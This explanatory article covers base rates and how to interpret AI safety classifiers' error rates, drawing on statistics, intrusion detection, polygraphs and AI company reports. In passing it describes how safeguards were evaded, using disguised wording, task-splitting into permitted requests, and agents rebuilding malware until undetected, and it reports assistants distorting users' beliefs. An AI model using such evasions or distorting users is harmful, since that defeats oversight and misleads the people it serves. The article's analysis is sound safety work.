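# Base rates and the true cost of safety classifier errors in deployment

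## What do a safety classifier's error rates measure?

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores AI traffic for one defined kind of harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, and triggers an action when the score passes a set level. Companies that sell access to large language models run these classifiers alongside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use them to stop dangerous requests, find accounts that misuse the service, and counter jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should prevent). Many classifiers are language models themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of prompted or specially trained Claude models that run at the same time, each looking for a different violation.

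All classifiers make mistakes. They flag harmless traffic and let harmful traffic through. Developers publish rates for both errors, but rates with nearly the same name can have very different denominators.

### From a score to an action

The simplest classifier scores only the user's prompt or only the model's reply, and either design can miss an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past an Anthropic system that scored prompts and replies separately. They told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers switched to a classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches as the model writes, and can cut the reply off partway.

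On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the safety checks cover everything the model takes in, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* therefore warns users that text they never typed can cause a block. Some systems look at whole accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns. The reason for doing so, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), is that a single message may seem harmless when the pattern across several conversations does not.

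A classifier gives each input a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, an exchange that scores 0.79 passes and one that scores 0.81 triggers the action. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 will catch more attacks but also flag more harmless traffic. On a given classifier, one threshold fixes both error rates, so the developer can't set them separately. Developers commonly choose the threshold by deciding how much ordinary traffic they are willing to interrupt. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it at the point where the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

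What happens above the threshold varies a great deal:

- The system can refuse, or stop a reply midway. It can also add instructions that steer the model's answer.
- It can use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Fable 5 hands flagged biology requests to another model, Claude Opus 5, and tells the user so.
- It can pass the case to a person. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at flagged accounts and conversations in context, and may dismiss the flag or ban the user, who can appeal.
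- OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.
- A developer can also tighten the rules for one account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

A mistaken flag does not always lead to a mistaken ban. If a reviewer dismisses the flag, the error is the classifier's and not that of the enforcement system as a whole. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to flags, bans or some other action.

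### Four outcomes and five rates

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges, and 90 of those are attacks. Each exchange falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is an attack and whether the classifier flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 (true positives) | 10 (misses, or false negatives) | 100 |
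| Benign | 4,910 (false positives, or false alarms) | 9,994,990 (true negatives) | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Five rates come out of this table.

| Rate | Other names | Fraction | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate (TPR) | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | | flagged benign cases ÷ all benign cases | 4,910 ÷ 9,999,900 ≈ 0.0491% |
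| Positive predictive value (PPV) | precision | flagged attacks ÷ all flagged cases | 90 ÷ 5,000 = 1.8% |
| Base rate | prevalence | all attacks ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001% |
| Flag rate | | all flagged cases ÷ all cases | 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.05% |

The 4,910 false positives make up 0.0491% of benign exchanges but 98.2% of all flags. Someone who hears only that "the classifier is wrong 0.05% of the time" will not guess the second figure.

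An operator of a real service has only the bottom row of this table, which shows how many exchanges the classifier flagged and how many it let pass. Filling in the cells above requires someone to judge which exchanges were attacks. The flag rate is therefore the only one of the five rates that an operator can calculate from its logs alone, which probably explains why it is reported so often.

Research papers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing two classifiers before anyone has picked a threshold. But it doesn't include the threshold or the base rate, so an operator can't use it alone to work out how many users the deployed system will interrupt.

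### When a refusal rate is a flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real Claude traffic and report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused and also call the "refusal rate". The denominator is all traffic, and the refused queries include any real attacks the classifier caught. Anthropic's post on the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". That would be a false-positive rate, which excludes attacks from both the numerator and the denominator.

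How much does the swap matter? Write *f* for the flag rate, *b* for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate. Flags on real attacks make up *b* × *d* of all traffic, so the false-positive rate is

FPR = (*f* − *b* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

In the made-up service this is (0.05% − 0.0009%) ÷ 0.99999, or 0.0491%, which is close enough to the 0.05% flag rate for practical purposes. The approximation holds whenever attacks are much rarer than flags, whatever the detection rate, because *b* × *d* cannot exceed *b*. It fails when attacks are about as common as flags. If 3,000 of the 10 million exchanges were attacks and the classifier caught 2,700 of them, only 2,300 of the 5,000 flags would be false, and the false-positive rate would be 0.023%, less than half the flag rate.

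For any classifier that beats guessing, the flag rate is higher than the false-positive rate, so a developer who reports the flag rate as the false-positive rate overstates the burden on harmless traffic. The difference is probably small for Anthropic's system, which looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because few people make them. But that is an assumption about the base rate, which the 0.05% figure does not establish.

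The word "refusal" can also cause confusion, because models refuse some requests as a result of their training, with no classifier involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused 0% of a set of benign but sensitive test prompts when run without product-specific instructions and with the production classifiers switched off. In the deployed product, a request can be refused by the model or blocked by a classifier, and the same document says that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses.

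### One request, one session, one account

Every rate so far counted exchanges. Counting something else gives a different number for the same system on the same traffic.

Suppose a classifier flags each benign request with a probability of 0.05%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 1% in a session of 20 benign requests, and about 39% for someone who sends 1,000 in a month. The same error rate can be reported as one benign request in 2,000 or as about two in five of these heavy users every month, although the second sounds much worse.

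Real flags are not independent, so the true figures for sessions and users will usually be lower than this calculation gives. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that if they switch back to the model after a fallback while the original request is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again. People who work in biology or security will also trigger it far more often than other users. Five thousand flags could reach 5,000 people once each or 250 people 20 times each, and the flag rate per request would be the same. That rate can also understate the disruption. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, so one flag can affect every later request in the session.

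When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The 0.05% above is a share of queries, not sessions, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Fable's classifiers were up to a hundred times more intrusive. They may well have been more intrusive, since they covered many more topics.

The unit of counting also changes the detection rate. If the 100 attack exchanges in the made-up service all came from five accounts, and the 90 flagged exchanges included at least one from each account, the classifier found 90% of the attacks and 100% of the attackers. Counting by a larger unit can also lower the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations, because a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions and accounts, into something harmful. Testers whom Anthropic hired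 to attack Fable 5.1 did roughly this in 10 sessions, splitting a forbidden task into requests that the policy allows, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to verify the fix. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), though only with help from a second, weaker model. The classifier therefore missed four attacks if we count by task, even though it classified every request correctly.

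One person can open several accounts, and a business account may carry the traffic of thousands of customers, so a "per user" rate needs a note on whether "user" means an account or a person.

### False by the policy, or false in fact

Using the two-by-two table requires knowing which exchanges are attacks. In cybersecurity that is often the hardest part, because an attacker and a defender can send the same request. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a list, in four categories, of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. "Dual-use" here describes requests whose answers help with legitimate work but could also help with an attack.

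| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, moving stolen data out | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
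| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | allow; any block is likely a false positive |

The safety margin is content that a developer blocks, although it is probably harmless, because it is close to harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin is meant partly to reduce the number of harmful requests the classifier misses. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary reaches only content in the margin, which is of little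 use to an attacker.

The classifier might block a penetration tester with a signed contract who asks Fable 5 to help break into a client's network. This is a true positive under the written policy, which lists penetration testing, but a false positive when judged by actual harm, since nobody was going to get hurt. Blocking a software engineer's routine debugging request is a false positive by both standards.

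Anthropic uses the term "false positive" in more than one way. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) first explains false positives as cases where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content, and later as very low-risk requests that fall within the safety margin. The Fable 5.1 system card defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read strictly, that definition could exclude every request in the margin, because Anthropic blocks those on purpose. I doubt the company means it so strictly, but a reader of a published false-positive rate needs to know whether it counts those requests.

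The choice between judging by harm and judging by the policy can outweigh every other difference between two classifiers. If 3,000 of the made-up service's 4,910 false alarms hit penetration testers and others whose requests the policy says to block, the same classifier on the same traffic has a positive predictive value of 1.8% judged by harm and about 62% (3,090 ÷ 5,000) judged by the policy.

The policy standard is practical because a grader can apply it with only the transcript and the written rules. Actual harm depends, as Anthropic says of high-risk dual use, on who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a transcript often doesn't show. But the developer writes the rules, and even if the classifier blocks the same requests, the false-positive rate falls when the rules prohibit more and rises when they prohibit less. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for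 flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1's policy allows all users to look for flaws in source code but still blocks this in compiled programs, even though Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to do it there. Blocking a difficult source-code search was therefore a correct detection in July but would have been a false positive in September.

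## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

In the made-up service, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags only about one benign exchange in 2,000, yet 98.2% of its flags are false. The classifier is working properly, but benign exchanges outnumber attacks by almost 100,000 to 1, so even a very small error rate on benign traffic produces far more false flags than there are attacks.

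### From counts to Bayes' theorem

The classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) is 1.8%, because 90 of its 5,000 flags are real. Replacing the counts with shares gives a formula that works for any amount of traffic. With *b* again standing for the base rate and *d* for the detection rate, real flags make up *b* × *d* of all exchanges and false flags make up (1 − *b*) × FPR, so

PPV = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

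This is Bayes' theorem. A developer can measure the probability of a flag given an attack by running test attacks. The theorem converts that into the probability of an attack given a flag, which is what a reviewer wants to know. The denominator is the flag rate. In the example, the formula gives 0.000009 ÷ 0.0005, or 1.8%, as before.

The same theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare attacks with benign exchanges instead of with the total. Before the classifier has run, the odds that an exchange is an attack are 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio, *d* ÷ FPR, measures how much more often the classifier flags an attack than a benign exchange. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.000491, or about 1,833. Multiplying the two gives the odds after a flag:

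prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1,833 ≈ 0.0183.

That is one real flag for about every 55 false ones, or 1.8% once more.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the classifier's performance from the mix of traffic it screens. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of slides for psychology students, applies one diagnostic test in two clinics. The test detects 87.5% of patients who have the disorder and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75 in both clinics. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

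### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The table gives the positive predictive value of a classifier that detects 90% of attacks.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 64.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 8.3% | 15.3% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.89% | 1.8% | 47.4% |
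| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 8.3% |

The predictive value is close to 47% whenever the false-positive rate equals the base rate. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also fall tenfold to keep the predictive value the same. With one attack per 100,000 exchanges, a false-positive rate of 1%, which may look respectable in a test report, produces more than 1,100 false flags for every correct one.

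At least half of all flags are real when real flags are no fewer than false ones, that is, when *b* × *d* ≥ (1 − *b*) × FPR. Dividing both sides by (1 − *b*) gives the condition

FPR ≤ *d* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*),

or detection rate times the odds of an attack. For the made-up service this is 0.9 ÷ 99,999, about 0.0009%, or one benign exchange in 111,000. Over 9,999,900 benign exchanges that allows about 90 false alarms, as it must, since the classifier catches 90 attacks. It actually raises 4,910, about 55 times too many. For nine flags in ten to be real, it could afford only 10.

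Better detection hardly raises the predictive value. If the classifier caught all 100 attacks and raised the same 4,910 false alarms, its predictive value would go from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving the false alarms instead would take it to 3.5%. The detection rate can't go above 100%, while the false-positive rate can in principle keep falling by factors of ten. Still, catching the ten extra attacks may matter far more to the developer than the predictive value does.

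### Why high accuracy says so little

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier sorts correctly. The made-up classifier is right about 90 attacks and 9,994,990 benign exchanges, which makes it 99.95% accurate. If the operator switched it off and treated every exchange as benign, the only errors would be the 100 missed attacks, and accuracy would rise to 99.999%.

Psychologists knew about this problem in the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined the tests that clinicians used to classify patients. They held that a test must let clinicians make more correct decisions than they could make from the base rates alone. They complained that nobody could apply this standard to most published tests, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

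Vrieze gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. At one cutoff score, the scale identifies every case and correctly clears 68% of non-cases. When 45% of the people tested are cases, the scale classifies 82% of them all correctly, compared with 55% for labeling everyone a non-case. When only 16% are cases, the scale classifies 74% correctly, compared with 84% for labeling everyone a non-case.

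For rare attacks, Meehl and Rosen's standard is the same as requiring more than half of all flags to be real. Compared with flagging nothing, a classifier corrects one error with each attack it catches and adds one with each false alarm, so it is more accurate only if caught attacks outnumber false alarms. The made-up classifier fails by a wide margin. But the standard treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would accept, so failing it is a weak reason to switch the classifier off.

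The share of unflagged exchanges that are benign, which medical writers call the negative predictive value, is no more helpful. In the example, only 10 of 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges are attacks, so the figure is 99.9999%. If the classifier had caught only 10 attacks instead of 90, with the same number of flags, the figure would still be 99.9991%. An operator could truthfully say in either case that "over 99.999% of the traffic we let through is safe", and the figure would be about 99.999% with no classifier at all. To judge how well the classifier catches attacks, the operator has to compare the number of misses with the number of attacks.

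### Suicidal patients, intruders and spies

In *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, Rosen (1954) described the limits of predicting suicide and noted that they apply to any infrequent event. Later data support this. Alex Pokorny assessed 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston and rated 803 of them as high-risk (*Pokorny's complaint*, 2017). Over the next five years, 30 of those 803 men died by suicide, so 96.3% of the high-risk ratings were false positives. Another 37 men rated lower-risk also died by suicide, so the ratings missed more than half of the suicides.

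Machine learning has not removed the difficulty. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and an algorithm with those ratios has a predictive value of 11% to 17%. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, the same algorithm has a predictive value of 0.06% to 0.10%. The made-up classifier, with its likelihood ratio of 1,833, separates attacks from benign traffic far better than these models separate patients, but attacks are so rare that its predictive value is still only 1.8%.

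The base rate also depends on the unit counted and the period covered. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) models patients who have just left psychiatric hospital and estimates about 77 false positives per correct prediction over a year, but 4,600 or more over a single day, because far fewer deaths occur within a day. A safety classifier that scores single requests has a similarly narrow window. An account that sends one attack among 1,000 requests is an attacker's account, but 99.9% of its requests are benign.

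Axelsson (2000) applied the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network of a few dozen users that generates a million log records a day. There are two attempted break-ins a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. The base rate is therefore 1 in 50,000, twice that of the made-up AI service.

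| Detection rate | False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | about 2% |

A security officer might be able to investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would bother if 98 of them were false, and thought that a low share of real alarms would soon teach the officer to ignore them all. No experiments on security staff supported this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, its false alarms affect users rather than a security officer.

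The paper concluded that detectors are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, and that people should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect to catch. When Axelsson compared published test results with the required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, mostly ones that looked for known attack patterns, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the test. The target depends on a base rate that Axelsson called subjective and on the assumption that every intrusion is equally hard to detect.

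The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) does the same calculation for people. It supposes that a government agency gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and compares the results at two thresholds. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which the council's committee thought was higher than the evidence supported.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
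|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of all employees classified correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The friendly threshold looks better on both of the last two rows, but it misses eight of the ten spies. A developer can improve a classifier's predictive value in the same way, by raising the threshold until only the most blatant attacks trigger it. Predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate at the same threshold.

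The National Research Council committee advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees. It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failed result should only start a detailed investigation and should never be the basis for a personnel decision. It also worried that when employees pass, officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions.

### Why people overlook the base rate

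*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) describes how Meehl and Rosen noticed their fellow clinicians confusing two probabilities. The clinicians treated the chance that a patient with a condition shows a certain sign as the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition. People make the same mistake when they hear that a classifier "catches 90% of attacks" and conclude that a flagged input is 90% likely to be an attack.

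It is easy to confuse the chance that a terrorist sets off an alarm with the chance that someone who sets off an alarm is a terrorist. De Carli, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, a lecture for software security students, describes an airport scanner that is "90% accurate" and screens 3,000 people, one of them a terrorist. The slides first define the 90% as the chance that someone who sets off the scanner is a terrorist. Three slides later, they correctly calculate that chance as 0.3%, now using 90% as the chance that the scanner flags a terrorist, without mentioning the change.

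Research has found that people sometimes give new evidence too little weight and sometimes too much. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, recounts that Ward Edwards and other early researchers found people too slow to change their minds. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later showed that people often ignore base rates altogether. In some experiments, people did use base rates when the experimenter supplied them, but even irrelevant ones swayed their answers. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons, despite their training, also neglected base rates to varying degrees when responding to clinical scenarios.

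One of those scenarios concerns a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The prior probability of a fracture is 5%, and the scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of patients without one. Few people can tell from those percentages how likely a positive scan is to be right. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single imagined group, make this easier to see. Of 2,000 such patients, 100 have a fracture, and the scan finds 85 of them. The other 1,900 have none, but the scan wrongly flags 475. So 85 of 560 positive scans are right, or about 15%. UNSW's *Probability and Base Rate Neglect*, a university teaching page, uses the same method for breast cancer screening. In its example, 9 of the women who test positive have cancer and 99 do not, so about 8% of positive results are right.

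Counts help because they already include the base rate. A reader who has 85 and 475 needs only one addition and one division, and doesn't have to remember to weight by prevalence. In a 1995 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, people reasoned correctly in 16% of problems that used probabilities and in 46%, still less than half, of those that used natural frequencies. For a safety classifier, "of 5,000 flags, about 90 are real attacks" is probably the clearest way to report the result, provided the 90 is a sound estimate.

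### What a low predictive value leaves open

A flag that is wrong 98% of the time can still be very informative. In the made-up service, it raises the probability of an attack from 0.001% to 1.8%, an 1,800-fold increase. A reviewer who read all 5,000 flagged exchanges would find 90 attacks, but would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen exchanges, on average, to find one.

The 1.8% is also an average across all flags, and an exchange that scores far above the threshold is usually more likely to be an attack than one that barely crosses it. If the 500 highest-scoring flags contained 60 of the attacks, 12% of those flags would be real, compared with 0.7% of the remaining 4,500. An operator who keeps the scores can send the highest-scoring flags to reviewers first.

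Some false positives are still cases that need attention. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* (2023) followed Norwegian adolescents whom a statistical model had wrongly classed as having attempted suicide. They were between 3 and 7 times as likely to report a first attempt later as those whom the model had correctly cleared, depending on how strict the threshold was. It is not known whether anything similar holds for AI users. Someone flagged for an innocent question about toxicology may be no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack later, and it would be unfair to assume otherwise.

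The lowest predictive value an operator can tolerate depends on how the operator responds to a flag, and therefore on how much harm each kind of error does. At 1.8%, banning every flagged user would be indefensible, but asking a reviewer to look at the exchange might be sensible. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a policy that specifies how long to wait before responding.

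These figures also depend on the assumption of 100 attacks. With 1,000 attacks in the same 10 million exchanges, and the same two error rates, the classifier would raise about 5,810 flags, and 15.5% of them would be real attacks. An operator who sees only the number of flags can't tell whether the increase came from more attacks or from a change in harmless traffic.

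## How common are attacks and misuse in real traffic?

Replacing the assumed 100 attacks with a measured number requires searching a whole body of traffic, including everything the classifier let through. AI companies rarely publish the results of such searches. Anthropic did in August 2026, after discovering that it had left some of its classifiers switched off.

### 133 million exchanges without a filter

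Anthropic collects feedback on its models from contractors who work for outside vendors. Its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no old flags to examine and had to search the raw transcripts.

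Claude Sonnet 5 first screened every message the contractors had sent for harmful biological content and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

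The base rate depends on which of these transcripts count.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Number ÷ 133 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All that the model marked high risk | 1,197 | 1 in 111,000 |
| Without those from Anthropic's own teams | 440 | 1 in 302,000 |
| Without red-teaming as well | 62 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Clearly concerning misuse, after staff had read the 62 | 0 | none found |

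The rate in the first row is close to the made-up service's 1 in 100,000, but 95% of those transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose task was to provoke the model. Using it as the rate of attempted bioweapons misuse would overstate the true rate by a factor of at least 19.

The last column also divides transcripts by exchanges, although one transcript can hold many exchanges. If the average were five, there would have been 26.6 million transcripts, and 62 of them would be 1 in 429,000. Accounts of the incident disagree on the unit, however. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, refers to 133 million "conversations". If that is right, no conversion is needed. The 62 transcripts came from at most 62 of the 50,000 contractors, or at most about 1 in 800.

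The zero in the last row is uncertain for two reasons. First, the blog commentary describes the finding more narrowly, as no misuse that gave attackers usable help, whereas a base rate should also include failed attempts. Second, the checks that The Next Web describes covered only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged or that came from red-teaming, so they could not show how many attacks the model had missed in the rest. Correcting the count for missed attacks would require knowing how often the model misses them.

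Red-teaming is another weak spot. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like ordinary work, and staff only sampled red-teaming transcripts.

Contractors differ from the public in ways that could push the rate up or down. They were at work, and their employers presumably knew who they were, which should discourage anyone planning a crime. But Anthropic found that many vendors had no screening that could stop a would-be weapon maker. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and used the models outside their assigned work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought they probably didn't want a biological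 weapon and worried more that they were copying the model's abilities.

The review still supports the rough conclusion that attempts to get help with biological weapons were very rare among these contractors. If all 62 transcripts had been attacks, each with one attack exchange, and the public behaved the same way, about one in 1,200 of the made-up classifier's flags would be correct. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, and thezvi agreed.

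### Attackers in public traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted on its public service between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases can't give a base rate because they have no denominator, but they do show how one determined attacker's activity can spread across many requests.

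One of the groups, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. In another case, AI agents did nearly all of the work when suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

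Automation of this kind makes the base rate per account differ from the rate per exchange. If the made-up service's 10 million exchanges came from 100,000 accounts, and the only attacker sent 5,000 automated requests, attackers would make up 1 in 100,000 accounts but attacks would make up 1 in 2,000 exchanges. If the operator banned that account, both rates would drop to zero until the next attacker arrived, so a yearly average would be wrong for almost every week.

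Counting by account can also attribute misuse to the wrong person. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys, which let software use a model on the owner's account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Those attacks would have appeared in the logs under the key owner's account.

The evidence supports the claim that a few actors can account for a large share of the most serious harm, but it doesn't show that most misuse comes from a few persistent groups. Anthropic says that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards. However, a collection of notable cases will include such groups whether they are common or rare, and it will leave out people who try something once and give up.

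The biology cases also raise the question of what counts as misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) describes five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Grant applicants are usually scientists, and this one may not have intended any harm. Counting policy violations will therefore give a higher base rate than counting cases of actual harm.

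Until that report, Anthropic said, no company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). The public record therefore went from no cases to five in a single day, but this change in disclosure does not show whether attempts had become more common.

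### Harms without an attacker

Safety classifiers also screen for users who may be in danger themselves. These users far outnumber would-be weapon makers, and most are not trying to fool anyone.

In an October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.05% figure covers a broader category than the 0.15% figure because it includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan.

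OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the result. If the system that labels the messages wrongly marked one harmless message in 5,000, those errors would amount to 0.02% of messages, or two-fifths of the reported 0.05%. The estimates also depend on what people type, so they miss a suicidal person who asks ChatGPT only for recipes and might include a novelist writing about suicide. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people show the signs every week.

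Anthropic used an automated system called Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for a less obvious harm, "disempowerment", in which an assistant distorts what a user believes or takes over the user's decisions. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* reports that the most common severe pattern was distortion of the user's picture of reality, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or some 1,150 in the sample. About 1 in 6,000 conversations contained complete scripts for decisions that users carry out word for word. About 1 in 300 involved vulnerable users, such as those going through a major disruption in their lives.

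These rates are better read as measures of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone later believed or did. Asking users would not establish whether they had been harmed, since they reported higher satisfaction when the assistant was distorting their beliefs. Complaints will also be a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because attackers conceal their attacks and users whose beliefs are being distorted may not know there is anything to report.

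The study also found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users may have changed, or they may have started giving feedback on different things. As models get better at basic tasks, people also have fewer failures to complain about, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback. Suppose 10 of 1,000 feedback reports involve disempowerment. If the other 990 fall by half, the share involving disempowerment rises from 1% to about 2%, even though disempowerment is no more common than before.

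### Why there is no single base rate

Applying the made-up classifier's error rates to each of these figures shows how much depends on the harm.

| Harm and population | Base rate | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology among contractors, if all 62 transcripts were attacks | 1 in 2.1 million exchanges | 0.09% |
| Attacks in the made-up service | 1 in 100,000 exchanges | 1.8% |
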